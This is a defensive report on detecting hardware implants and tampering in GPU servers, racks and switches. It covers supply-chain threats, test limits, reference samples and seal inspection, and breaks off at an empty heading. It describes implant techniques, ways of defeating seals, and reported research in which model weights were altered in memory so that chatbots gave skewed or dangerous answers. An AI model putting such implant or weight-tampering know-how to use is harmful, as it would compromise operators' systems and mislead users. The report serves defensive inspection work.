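# Detecting physical tampering in GPU servers and network switches

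## What is being inspected and what tampering can look like

Hardware tampering is the deliberate, hidden alteration of electronic equipment, usually to spy on its users or gain access to their systems, and sometimes to make it fail. Many companies handle a server or network switch before it reaches a data center. Foundries make its chips, other factories make and assemble its circuit boards, and freight companies and resellers may hold the finished machine for weeks. Anyone along that route with enough access and skill could add a part, swap one or change a circuit. An implant is a component that someone adds or substitutes to tamper with the equipment. The wider term, hardware Trojan, covers any malicious change to a circuit, on a board or inside a chip.

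Physical inspection means looking for these changes in the delivered machine itself, by photographing it, X-raying it, measuring it or taking it apart. The inspector does not rely on the machine's own software, which may show nothing wrong after tampering. The difficulty depends first on how much there is to inspect, and AI equipment contains a great deal.

### Servers, racks and switches

Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Servers commonly hold eight of them. NVIDIA, the leading GPU maker, sells the core of such a server as HGX, a baseboard that carries eight GPU modules, currently with Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra or Rubin chips. Each module is a small circuit board that plugs into the baseboard. Another board holds the central processor (CPU), which runs the operating system and sends work to the GPUs. A server manufacturer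 then adds network cards, drives, power supplies, cooling and a case. The finished server therefore contains at least ten substantial circuit boards, not counting network cards, and they often come from more than one company.

Rack-scale systems are larger still. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 links 72 GPUs so closely that they behave as one accelerator. The rack holds 18 compute trays, nine switch trays and a spine of 5,000 copper cables, according to Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*. Each compute tray contains two main boards, which NVIDIA calls Superchips. Each Superchip carries two GPUs and a CPU on a circuit board that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* describes as extremely thick. The middle of the tray holds a coolant manifold and a midplane, which is a circuit board with connectors on both sides, according to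 Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level*. The midplane replaces loose internal cables, so NVIDIA advertises the trays as cable-free, although the spine behind them uses cables.

A data-center switch, which passes traffic between servers, is simpler. It usually has one main board with a large switching chip, a small processor that runs the network operating system, fans, power supplies, and a row of metal cages at the front for pluggable optical or copper modules. Some newer designs, including switches NVIDIA has in production, move the optics from the cages into the switching chip's package, so an inspector has fewer modules to remove and examine separately.

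### What is on a board, and what covers it

A printed circuit board is a stack of copper layers separated by insulating sheets. Narrow copper lines called traces carry signals, and broad copper planes carry power and ground. Small copper-plated holes called vias connect the layers. Some vias run through the whole board and are visible on both faces, while others begin and end inside it and cannot be photographed.

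Most of the large chips come in ball grid array (BGA) packages, which are soldered to the board through a grid of small balls on their underside. Once a chip is in place, a camera can capture only its lid and perhaps the outermost row of joints. Thousands of resistors and capacitors surround the large chips, many of them only about a millimeter long.

Two less conspicuous parts matter for tampering. One is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the board with its own processor and network access. Administrators use it to reconfigure a server, monitor its hardware and install firmware even when the server is off, as NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains. Whoever controls the BMC has lasting access that the operating system may never detect. The other is the flash memory that stores firmware, the low-level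 software a machine runs before its operating system loads. This memory is usually a separate small chip connected to a processor by a handful of wires, which carry everything the processor reads at startup.

Cooling hardware hides much of this. Air-cooled machines have finned metal heat sinks on their hottest chips. Vera Rubin trays instead have cold plates, which are metal blocks with coolant running through them. Zuhair's *Here's a Look at One of the World's Most Complex AI Systems* reports dedicated plates for both the GPUs and the CPU. A cold plate blocks the view from above, and its metal weakens X-rays. Removing one is a poor way to inspect a working machine, because it means disconnecting coolant lines and replacing the heat-conducting material underneath.

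### How many layers and how many parts

A desktop computer's main board commonly has four to eight copper layers. TrendForce's *Rubin's Cableless Architecture and ASIC High-Layer HDI Designs* (2025) puts the Rubin switch tray at 24 layers, and the midplane and certain other boards in the system at up to 104. TrendForce, a market research firm, produced these figures before full production, and NVIDIA's final boards may differ. Surface photographs cannot show the 22 inner layers of a 24-layer board.

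The commonly cited part count for a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack is 1.3 million. *Inside NVIDIA 1.3 Million-Part Puzzle* (2026), a summary of a CNBC television segment for which NVIDIA showed its prototype, gives this figure. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* repeats it and adds that about 1,300 of the parts are chips and that the rack weighs about 4,000 pounds (1,800 kg). Another summary of CNBC's reporting, *Nvidia Vera Rubin First Look* (2026), gives 17,000 components for a unit of two GPUs and one CPU. The rack has 36 such units, which together contain about 612,000 components, a little under half the total. The figures are compatible, but neither summary explains what counts as a component, which might include screws.

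Inside the chips, part counts are no longer a useful guide to inspection. Each Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, so the GPUs in one rack have about 24 trillion.

### What an attacker can change, and when

*The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020), a survey of ways to find implants on circuit boards, distinguishes two kinds of tampering by when they happen. Seeding happens during manufacture, and interdiction happens while the finished equipment is on its way to the buyer. The timing limits what an attacker can physically do, as the table shows.

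| Physical change | What it might look like | When it is practical |
|---|---|---|
| Part added | An extra chip on exposed contacts, perhaps under a shield or heat sink | Seeding or interdiction |
| Part replaced | A memory chip, connector or resistor with different circuitry inside | Seeding or interdiction |
| Inner layer altered | A new trace or via, or a component buried between layers | Seeding; in transit only by swapping the whole board |
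| Chip altered | Changed transistors in an ordinary-looking package | Seeding at the chip's design or fabrication; in transit only by swapping the chip |
| Cable or module altered | Circuitry inside a plug or an optical transceiver | Seeding or interdiction |

Seeding is harder for the attacker than interdiction. According to Mehta and colleagues, it requires detailed knowledge of how the target company operates, but it gives wider control that is harder to notice. It can also put the same change into every unit of a product, in which case two machines from one batch will match even though both have been tampered with. Interdiction needs only a warehouse, a good technician and some time. It usually affects a few machines, which then differ from the rest of their batch, and the technician has to open and reclose the packaging.

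Attackers have many opportunities for seeding. NVIDIA counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries in the Vera Rubin supply chain. Most of them make nothing an attacker would want to alter, but an inspector cannot rule out tampering at the rest based on their reputation.

Some foreign parts are counterfeits rather than implants. Mehta and colleagues describe the case of Ehab Ashoor, who was convicted in 2010 over cloned Cisco network modules meant for US Marine Corps networks in Iraq. Clones are usually made for profit. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, also reports counterfeit chips entering distribution channels. A counterfeit and a malicious replacement can look the same in a photograph or an X-ray image.

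### Known interdictions and public demonstrations

The best-documented interdictions of hardware shipments are those by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter from June 2010, leaked by Edward Snowden. An NSA manager wrote in it that staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repackaged the goods and sent them on. Photographs showed staff opening a Cisco carton. In one case the beacon made contact only after several months.

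It is unclear from the newsletter whether a beacon was a chip or software. An NSA catalog that *Der Spiegel* published in December 2013 included both. One entry described a hardware implant for two models of Dell PowerEdge server. The implant sat on the motherboard, worked through the processors' debugging interface and kept the agency's software in place on the machine. The entry listed interdiction as the installation method. Other entries described tools that changed only the firmware of firewalls and routers. All this equipment is now well over a decade old, but the catalog shows that at least one agency considered implants on server boards worth making.

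Two researchers have since publicly demonstrated how small an implant can be. Trammell Hudson presented a proof of concept in December 2018, after *Bloomberg Businessweek* had reported implants on Supermicro server boards. The companies named in those reports denied them, and they remain disputed. Hudson found a single resistor on a Supermicro board, about 1.2 mm across, in the path of data to and from the BMC, and replaced it with a programmable chip less than 2.5 mm across that altered the data as it passed. Hudson did not try to conceal the chip, which was connected to the board by wires and clips. Hudson estimated that an attacker able to pay for a custom chip could shrink the circuit to about a hundredth of a square millimeter, but nobody has publicly built one.

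In 2019, Monta Elkins went further towards a finished implant by soldering a cheap commercial microcontroller, about 5 mm square, to the main board of a Cisco firewall. Its position on the board gave it access to the serial port without extra wires. When the firewall started up, the chip sent commands through that port as an administrator would, triggered the password recovery feature and created a new administrator account. *Wired* reported that the tools and parts cost around $200. Elkins said the chip could also have been hidden inside one of the metal shielding cans on the board.

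Neither researcher tested an implant against an inspector, so these demonstrations are not evidence of how often one would escape notice. They do help show where to look, because both implants used a slow, narrow connection to take control of a much more powerful machine. On an AI server, an attacker could likewise leave the GPUs and their fast links alone and work near the BMC, its flash memory or a debugging port.

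### Tampering that leaves nothing to see

An attacker who can rewrite firmware may not need an implant. A news report, *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, describes flaws that let an attacker install malicious firmware on a soldered memory chip through the BMC's update process. The chip is still genuine, and its markings and solder are unchanged. Such flaws are fairly common. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits, and in August 2026 TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported more than a dozen new vulnerabilities across HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and other makers.

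The research that CNN reported in October 2026 belongs in this class. According to Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, the tampering concerns the firmware and software of the computers that run the models. CNN's report, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), describes it less specifically as hacking "the hardware underpinning major AI models". The security firm Eclypsium did the work in partnership with NVIDIA, and Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents it as a demonstration of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning.

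The target was a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. A computer can check that a weights file is genuine when loading it, but a component with enough privileges can change the weights once they are in memory, and the earlier check won't detect this. Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap", according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). According to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, the researchers altered weights remotely, in an attack that takes less than a minute. One altered model gave a higher estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory access protections block this route.

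Nobody had to add, remove or alter a part, so the server would have looked ordinary in a photograph or X-ray image. Catching a firmware change requires a digital check, in which the inspector reads out the memory and compares its contents with the manufacturer's version. Physical inspection helps only when the attacker uses an implant to gain the same control, for instance by feeding the BMC altered firmware over the wires Hudson tapped.

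### Why factory tests can miss an implant

Factories test circuit boards electrically to find accidental defects, so the tests can miss a chip that someone added deliberately. Mehta and colleagues compare the main methods and conclude that each detects a hardware Trojan only if the Trojan disturbs something the test measures.

In-circuit testing measures resistance, capacitance and other quantities by placing probes on points of the finished board. The probes may be a bed of nails, which is a fixture of spring-loaded pins custom-made for one board design, or a few moving probes that visit the points in turn. The tester compares each reading with the value expected from the design files, which are the board layout, connection list and bill of materials. Those files don't list unauthorized parts, so the tester doesn't look for them. A chip that only monitors a signal line may change the reading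 by less than the test's tolerance. An implant like Hudson's, which replaces a resistor, is easier to detect because the tester may well measure that resistor, and the implant would then have to imitate it. But in-circuit testing is difficult on the dense, many-layered boards used in AI equipment, because probes cannot reach every connection.

In functional testing, a tester powers the board, gives it inputs like those it will receive in use and checks the outputs. This catches an implant that breaks something, which a competent attacker takes care to avoid. A functional test of Elkins's firewall might confirm that it passed traffic at full speed without checking whether it had gained a second administrator account.

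Boundary-scan testing uses circuitry inside the chips to check connections that probes cannot reach. Many chips have test cells at their pins, which a tester can access through a standard port called JTAG. The tester has one chip send a pattern of ones and zeros and another read it, which shows whether the connections between them are sound, including joints hidden under BGA packages. The scan does not cover every connection on the board, and an implant that sends no signal on a tested connection does not change the pattern.

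Factories also test the bare board before assembly to check that its connections match the design. In their summary table, Mehta and colleagues rate this test as unable to detect Trojans. That seems too strong for altered inner layers, since the test would register an unauthorized trace between two circuits as a short. In their text, they make the narrower, more defensible claim that a bare-board test cannot find implants added during assembly.

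The factory runs all four methods before the machine ships, so they cannot detect changes made during interdiction. Under seeding, the people who run the tests may be the people who altered the board. A buyer could repeat the tests on delivery, but would need the design files and equipment that Mehta and colleagues price at $20,000 or more for in-circuit testing and $50,000 or more for functional testing. They favor automated visual inspection, which they think could potentially detect every type of Trojan if it combined several kinds of imaging, but their comparison includes no measurements to support this.

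Two numbers measure how well a test detects tampering. The detection rate is the share of tampered units that the test flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine units that it flags by mistake. Neither number is much use alone, since a test that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate. Genuine boards are never identical, because manufacturing tolerances and changes of supplier produce normal differences, known as process variation. A factory sets its test limits wide enough to allow these differences, so an implant whose effect is no larger also passes. Tighter limits would catch more implants but also reject more good boards.

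It also matters whether a "unit" is a part, a board or a whole machine. A test that wrongly flags one genuine part in 10,000 would raise about 130 alarms if applied to every part of an untouched Vera Rubin rack.

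## Getting a trusted reference to compare against

To find tampering in photographs, X-ray images and electrical measurements of a board, an inspector usually has to know what the board should be like. Someone who had never seen a genuine server board could mistake a neatly soldered implant for part of the design. A few oddities are suspicious on their own, such as an unlabeled component on a board where all the others are labeled. For almost everything else, the inspector needs a reference, meaning something trustworthy to compare the delivered machine with.

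Even a good reference can show only that a device differs from it. Tampering could explain the difference, but so could a change of supplier. *PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to detect altered boards from their power networks, and states that the method does not identify the cause of a difference or anyone's intent.

The comparison also has to allow for normal differences between genuine units. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor say in *SoK*, their review of circuit board attacks and defenses, that they know of no comprehensive study of how large those differences are.

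### Why genuine units differ

Some differences between boards come from manufacturing variation. Copper and insulation vary slightly in thickness, and a cheap capacitor may be 10 or 20 percent off its nominal value. These differences are usually small, and an inspector can estimate them by measuring several good boards.

Approved part substitutions cause more trouble. A manufacturer usually approves more than one supplier for common parts, so that a shortage of one capacitor doesn't stop the production line. The factory may change supplier when a reel of parts runs out. The two suppliers' parts meet the same specification, but they can differ in color, markings, shape and high-frequency behavior. If ten positions on a board each have two approved parts, there are 1,024 legitimate versions of that board. One production lot will probably contain only a few of them, but the inspector's reference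 may come from a different lot.

Zhu and colleagues bought seven new desktop motherboards of one model, from two production lines, and traced an electrical difference between the lines to a single transistor. Both versions were legitimate, but for the experiment the researchers labeled one counterfeit and counted detecting it as a success. For a buyer whose only reference was the other version, each detection would have been a false alarm.

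Board revisions produce larger differences, because the manufacturer may move traces or add parts to fix a fault. These differences are easier to explain, since boards usually carry a printed revision number. But an attacker can print a false revision number, so the inspector should ask the manufacturer whether that revision exists and what changed in it.

The obvious remedy is to accept every approved version, which requires a list from the manufacturer. Accepting them all helps the attacker a little, because an implant that resembles any approved part will then pass a visual check.

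### A golden sample

A golden sample is a physical unit that the inspector trusts to be untampered. The manufacturer can obtain one most easily. A buyer can request one from the manufacturer, or buy one through another channel without saying who it is for. The inspector can photograph, X-ray and measure it in the same way as the delivered machines. One sample is not enough for electrical tests, because the inspector has to know how much untampered units vary. AI hardware is expensive, so few buyers will want to set several working units aside.

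A sample that traveled by a separate route is a good defense against interdiction but a poor one against seeding, because a factory that altered the delivered boards may have altered the sample too. Zhu and colleagues suggest reverse-engineering one board to establish that it is genuine. This is a large project for a board with dozens of layers, and the inspector still needs to know what the design should contain.

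*LASCA*, a paper on detecting Trojans in chips by their timing, rules out building a reference chip at a second, trusted foundry. Foundries' processes differ too much for one foundry's chip to serve as the reference for another's, and a small production run usually costs too much. Differences between factories probably matter less for boards, since a board from a second factory could still show where the parts belong even if its electrical measurements were slightly off.

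### Design files

The company that designed a board has these files, and the factory has copies. A cloud company that commissions its own server boards can get them too, but someone buying a proprietary GPU baseboard normally can't.

Design files can expose tampering during manufacture that comparison with a golden sample would miss. If the factory adds an unauthorized chip to every board, the golden sample will have it too, but the bill of materials won't list it. An inspector who has the layout files can also compare X-ray images of a board's inner layers with the copper pattern in the design.

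An attacker can defeat the comparison by changing the design files before production, so that the altered board matches them. Nothing on a finished board ties it to the file it was made from. The inspector should get the files from the designer rather than the factory, preferably with a digital signature made when the design was finished. The signature does not protect against an attacker who was already inside the design team.

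The files also give little information about what parts look like. A bill of materials lists a part number, and the datasheet for that part gives its dimensions. But Harrison and colleagues note that datasheets rarely describe surface texture or markings in enough detail, and that permitted dimensions vary widely. They conclude that physical inspection usually needs reference images. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) likewise reports that interpreting the results of chip imaging without a trusted baseline is subjective and error-prone.

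### A simulated signature

Electrical tests can work without a genuine sample board if software can predict that board's measurements from the design files. Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) tested this in *Parasitic Circus* on a board they designed. They count 242 components on it, including traces and vias. They measured the 1.8-volt network, one of three separate power networks on the board.

They sent a signal into that network at 5,000 frequencies between 1 megahertz (MHz) and 1 gigahertz and recorded how much of it reflected back. The resulting curve has a resonance, which shifts when someone adds or removes a component. They also used simulation software to predict this curve from the layout. The prediction depends on parasitics, the small unintended resistances and inductances in every real capacitor. According to Safa and colleagues, even the vendors may not know these values precisely,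 so the simulation used approximate ones.

The researchers compared the two curves using dynamic time warping, which allows local stretching and finds the pairing of points with the smallest total distance. Similar shapes get a low score even if one is slightly shifted. Some shift was present even with no components on the board, when simulation and measurement disagreed by 17.2 MHz. The researchers attributed this to impurities in the board material.

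Capacitors then stood in for tampering. Starting from the empty board, the researchers added capacitors in stages until there were nine, and at each stage compared the measured curve with simulations of every stage. The 242 components therefore describe the design, and the configurations they tested were much simpler. These are the scores, leaving out the empty board:

| Measured board | 2-capacitor simulation | 3-capacitor simulation | 5-capacitor simulation | 7-capacitor simulation | 9-capacitor simulation |
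|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 capacitors | 23.8 | 33 | 1,316 | 1,270 | 1,239 |
| 3 capacitors | 41.8 | 30 | 1,329 | 1,286 | 1,261 |
| 5 capacitors | 1,224 | 1,227 | 21.3 | 715 | 1,211 |
| 7 capacitors | 1,232 | 1,235 | 60.2 | 170 | 1,210 |
| 9 capacitors | 1,247 | 1,251 | 1,331 | 1,263 | 212 |

Each column is a design, and each row is a board that might be supplied as that design. Genuine boards are on the diagonal. Most mismatches score above 1,000, which looks like a comfortable margin.

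The seven-capacitor board scores 170 against its own simulation but only 60.2 against the five-capacitor one. Each comparison covers only a narrow band around the simulation's resonance, so scores in different columns cover different frequencies and should be compared with caution. But the 60.2 is a problem even within its own column, because a five-capacitor board with two capacitors added would score lower than some genuine boards do against their own designs.

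No single threshold separates the genuine boards from the mismatches in these numbers. Accepting all five genuine boards requires a threshold of at least 212, which would also accept the mismatches at 33, 41.8 and 60.2. A threshold below 33 would reject every mismatch, but it would also reject the genuine boards at 170 and 212.

A separate threshold for each design would work, because the genuine board has the lowest score in every column. For the seven-capacitor design, any threshold between 170 and 715 would work. But the inspector has to know in advance whether a genuine board will score about 20 or about 200, and the surest way to find out is to measure a genuine board, which is the golden sample that the method was supposed to replace. Safa and colleagues want the threshold set during design, but say that reliable thresholds still have to be worked out. They also assume that the inspector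 has a mix of genuine and tampered boards and can look for clusters in their scores. That might work, but the inspector would then be relying on the batch as well as the simulation.

The closest pair of scores is in the three-capacitor column, where the genuine board scores 30 and the board without the third capacitor scores 33. That capacitor sits on the neighboring 3.3-volt network, and the researchers count the difference as evidence that measuring one network can expose changes on another. But they report results for only one physical board, so a second genuine copy might also have scored 33.

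Safa and colleagues' test of counterfeit parts is even more ambiguous. They had no counterfeit capacitors, so they changed the parasitic values in the simulation, by factors of about 10 for inductance and 1.3 for resistance, and compared the result with the real boards. The scores rose to between 856 and 1,205. They conclude that the method could detect counterfeits whose parasitics differ this much. But the physical boards were genuine, so a good board can also score this badly when the simulation has the wrong values. The factors came from datasheets for similar capacitors from various vendors, which suggests that parts from a newly approved supplier could also be flagged as counterfeit.

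The experiment suggests that a simulation can predict the curve of a very simple board well enough to expose many added or missing capacitors. This may not carry over to an AI server. Even the six-layer desktop motherboard that Zhu and colleagues measured had more than 30 power networks and hundreds of components, and simulating a 24-layer board would require good parasitic values for thousands of parts. Safa and colleagues leave systems with hundreds of components to future work.

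*There's Waldo* (2025), which shares two authors with *Parasitic Circus*, trained a classifier on impedance measurements of deliberately altered boards. The classifier was 96.7% accurate and helps an investigator identify which component changed, but its training data came from physical boards. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, avoid needing a reference by looking for clusters in electromagnetic emissions, but from chips rather than boards. *COVERT* (2026), also on chips, observes that existing detection methods assume a trusted design, inside access to the design or the freedom to modify it, none of which a buyer of off-the-shelf processors has.

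### The rest of the batch

A buyer who orders hundreds of identical machines can use them as references for each other, because they should match. This doesn't require the manufacturer's cooperation. Repeated parts within one machine can also be compared, such as the eight GPU modules on a baseboard or the 18 compute trays in a rack. If someone intercepts the shipment and alters two of 200 machines, those two will be outliers, provided the measurement is sensitive enough to detect the change.

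Chowdhury, Mahapatra and colleagues tried the idea on a network of small single-board computers, including Raspberry Pis, in *A Golden-Free Approach to Detect Trojans in COTS Multi-PCB Systems*. They worked out from the design which boards and links should behave alike, then compared their power use, temperature, processor activity and network performance. In one test they replaced an Odroid XU4 board with a different model, the XU3. The power traces of the matching boards had differed by 11.6 to 22.4, again measured by dynamic time warping. The replacement's trace differed from the others by 95 to 153, well above the threshold of 25. However, swapping in a different computer is a much cruder change than adding a tiny chip, and the threshold was only slightly above the largest difference between matching boards.

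Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison fails when seeding has altered every unit in the same way, but they think an adversary is unlikely to corrupt every component of a large system with a distributed supply chain. That assumption is reasonable when the parts come from many makers, but less so for eight GPU modules from one production line. If only part of a production run was altered, the inspector finds two groups, as with the motherboards from two production lines, and cannot tell from the measurements which group is genuine or whether both are.

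One way to get a reference is to take a few units apart. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) proposes using magnetic images to sort a large number of chips into clusters, then dismantling one chip from each cluster and comparing it with the layout. The result for that chip is applied to its whole cluster. This can expose tampering even when every chip in a run is altered, because one chip is dismantled even if they all fall into a single cluster. The method works only if the measurement puts altered and clean chips in different clusters, and the inspector still needs the layout. Applying it to server boards would use up at least one board per cluster.

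Buying units from several lots or factories makes it harder for an attacker to alter all of them, but it brings in more approved part substitutions, which cause more false alarms.

### An earlier record of the same unit

The last option is to compare a machine with the manufacturer's earlier record of that same machine. Any substituted parts were already there when the record was made, so they don't raise an alarm. A board can match its earlier state closely. Zhu and colleagues removed and resoldered the main chip on five boards and found differences of 2.7 to 11.4, far below their alarm threshold of 100.

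Only someone who had the machine before the suspected tampering can make a reference record of it, which in practice means the manufacturer. The record works well for catching interdiction, where someone intercepts and alters the machine during shipping. If the factory altered the board before making the record, the record will include the implant, and a comparison won't reveal it. An attacker could also replace the record along with the machine, so the manufacturer should sign the record and send it separately.

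Most existing records are digital inventories. The US standards institute, NIST (2022), demonstrated how a buyer can check a delivered computer against information the vendor stored in it. The two servers in the demonstration, a Dell PowerEdge R650 and an HPE ProLiant DL360 Gen 10, were general-purpose models.

The NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends a similar check for every delivery. The manufacturer issues a Platform Certificate, a signed file that ties the machine to its model and serial number and lists its internal components. A reseller who changes the configuration adds a Delta Platform Certificate. On arrival, software verifies the signature and compares the list with the components in the machine.

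Cisco gives each Nexus 9000 data-center switch a cryptographic identity in a tamper-resistant chip, which makes the switch hard to clone but does not show that its board is unaltered. Cisco's NCS 500 routers go further. They compare their components with stored values at startup and do not boot if there is a mismatch. Shroff's *System Identity with Intent to Mitigate Critical Part Replacement* describes the same approach for the processors and other critical chips in routers and switches.

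All these checks are much better at finding a replaced component than an added one, because they depend on components that the machine can identify electronically, and an implant need not be identifiable that way. Hudson's chip replaced a resistor, which would not normally appear in such an inventory. To catch that kind of change, the manufacturer would have to keep a physical record of each unit, such as photographs, X-ray images or impedance measurements.

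### What to ask the vendor for

A buyer of proprietary boards is unlikely to get the layout, and the most useful alternative to ask for is probably photographs of each unit. Many factories already photograph boards automatically to look for assembly defects, so the vendor may only have to keep the images and link them to serial numbers. The buyer should ask for photographs of both sides of each board, taken before the heat sinks or cold plates go on.

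The next reference is a list of approved substitutions and board revisions, which would let the inspector dismiss many false alarms without calling the vendor. The *Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, provides a standard format for component information and guidance on how much is appropriate for each purpose. A vendor that refuses to share the list could still agree to check the inspector's photographs of particular parts against its own files, but the buyer would then have to trust the vendor's answer.

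The NSA says most server makers can supply Platform Certificates but some treat them as an optional extra, so the purchase order should specify them and require resellers to record any changes they make. It also recommends a contract clause under which any machine that fails the acceptance test counts as defective and is returned. A buyer who plans to photograph or X-ray machines should have the contract cover those inspections too, including who pays if a suspicious difference turns out to be an approved substitution, such as a different capacitor.

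## Checking seals, packaging and enclosures on arrival

When a machine arrives, the inspector first looks for signs that someone opened it on the way. The inspector needs only a record of how the shipment looked when the sender packed it, and doesn't need to know the board's design.

Recent thefts show that outsiders can reach these shipments. *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* (Tom's Hardware), citing an NBC report, puts thefts of data-center equipment in transit at more than $100 million since June 2026. The thieves' methods include phishing and false GPS signals. *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas* (Brink, 2026) reports that Oakland police have confirmed a grand theft investigation into the missing shipment.

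The motive in these cases appears to be resale, and the reports do not mention implants. Interdiction is also harder than theft, because the attacker must return the goods before anyone becomes suspicious. But stolen cargo sometimes turns up intact. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, reports that the thieves left the trailer undamaged. If police recover a stolen shipment of real servers, the buyer should treat them as possibly altered even if nothing is missing.

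### The order of the check

The inspector starts with the shipping records, comparing the planned route, dates and weight with the carrier's log. An unexplained stop or change of carrier is weak evidence of tampering on its own, since freight is often late for ordinary reasons, but it justifies a closer look at everything else. The inspector then checks the outer packaging and its seals, any inner boxes and bags, and finally the machine's labels, screws and intrusion log.

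The inspector also needs a list of the seals, with their positions, serial numbers and photographs. Johnston (2006) points out in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* that often the only notice that a package has a seal is on the seal itself. Someone who removes the seal cleanly then leaves no sign that it was there. The sender should transmit the list separately from the shipment, as with other records of the machine.

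### How each protection is meant to show an opening

A seal breaks easily and is supposed to be hard to repair, so that opening the package or enclosure leaves visible damage. Unlike a lock, it is not meant to keep anyone out.

An adhesive label seal is a fragile film or tape stuck across a joint in a case or carton, which should tear or deform when peeled. Cable, strap and bolt seals close crates and truck doors. Their parts lock together permanently, so people usually have to cut the seal to get in. A serial number makes it harder to fit a new one unnoticed. Bolt seals are often strong enough to serve as locks too. Some cable seals contain a bundle of optical fibers. The sender photographs the end of the bundle, and a second photograph on arrival will look different if anyone has cut or replaced it.

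Glitter nail polish also relies on a random pattern. The sender paints it over a screw and photographs it. Anyone who turns the screw disturbs the polish, and a fresh coat will have its glitter in different places. Motherboard's *It'll take more than glitter nail polish to stop snooping* describes a proposal by two security specialists, Michaud and Lackey, to compare this photograph with a later one by flicking rapidly between them, a technique astronomers call blink comparison.

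A few small computer makers already sell this as a service. According to Purism's *Anti interdiction*, the company can put glitter polish on some or all of a computer's screws, add custom tape to the bag and box, and photograph everything, including the inside of the case. Qubes OS's *NitroPC Pro* describes a desktop computer that ships with a seal on each case screw, with photographs sent by email. *Random Mosaic* (2021) uses beans, lentils and colored rice to make the random pattern. These methods suit a careful owner checking a single computer. A Vera Rubin rack has 27 compute and switch trays, so its buyer would probably want software to compare the photographs.

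Many servers have a chassis intrusion switch under the lid that detects when the lid comes off, and they record the event in the BMC's log. The switch detects only lid removal, and it needs a battery to do so while the server is unplugged. An attacker who controls the BMC may also be able to clear the log.

A conductive mesh, a wrapping of thin conductors around a circuit board, gives much finer coverage. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes an electrical reading, and the device then erases its secret keys. IBM's 4767, a plug-in card that protects cryptographic keys, uses such a mesh. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues note in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) that meshes are costly to make, difficult to extend to a whole server and impossible to reseal after opening.

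### How easily people defeat seals

Much of the published evidence on seals comes from Johnston's team, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne. They count a seal as defeated if someone can get past it and reseal the container without leaving evidence that the usual inspection would find.

Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, used simple tools to defeat all 94 seal designs they studied, including 28 adhesive tapes, 18 metal cable seals, 10 bolt seals and three electronic seals. The 132 attacks they demonstrated took between 3 seconds and 125 minutes, averaging 4.3 minutes.

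By 2006 the team had studied 244 designs in detail and defeated all of those too. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, summarize the results:

| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of repeating the attack | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

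The average time is lower than in 1996 at least partly because it covers only the fastest attack on each seal. The times are for one practiced person working alone. At 1.4 minutes each, that person could get past 100 seals in under two and a half hours, well within the time an agency would have if it diverted a truck overnight.

Expensive seals were hardly better, since each extra dollar in price added an average of 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal. Electronic seals have more parts to attack, and Johnston found that inspectors tend to trust the electronic reader even when the seal is obviously damaged. Of the 244 designs, 46 were in use somewhere for nuclear safeguards. *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (Johnston, 2006) recommends assuming that manufacturers and users greatly overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat.

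These figures measure the attacker's effort, not the detection rate. Two smaller tests involved inspectors. In one, at a security symposium in 2006, about 70 tamper-detection experts examined food and drug packages, some of which a student had opened and reclosed using simple methods. The experts did no better than random guessing. Food packaging is not a cargo seal, but *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) lists adhesive labels, glued boxes and tamper-evident bags among the packaging the team could open and reclose without obvious traces. Servers commonly travel in similar materials.

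In the other test, the team forged ancient-style clay seal impressions, and volunteers misjudged nearly a third of the samples. The forgeries were 7.5 to 9.5 percent smaller than the originals because the molds had shrunk, but this is hard to see without a genuine impression to compare side by side.

### Inspecting seals well

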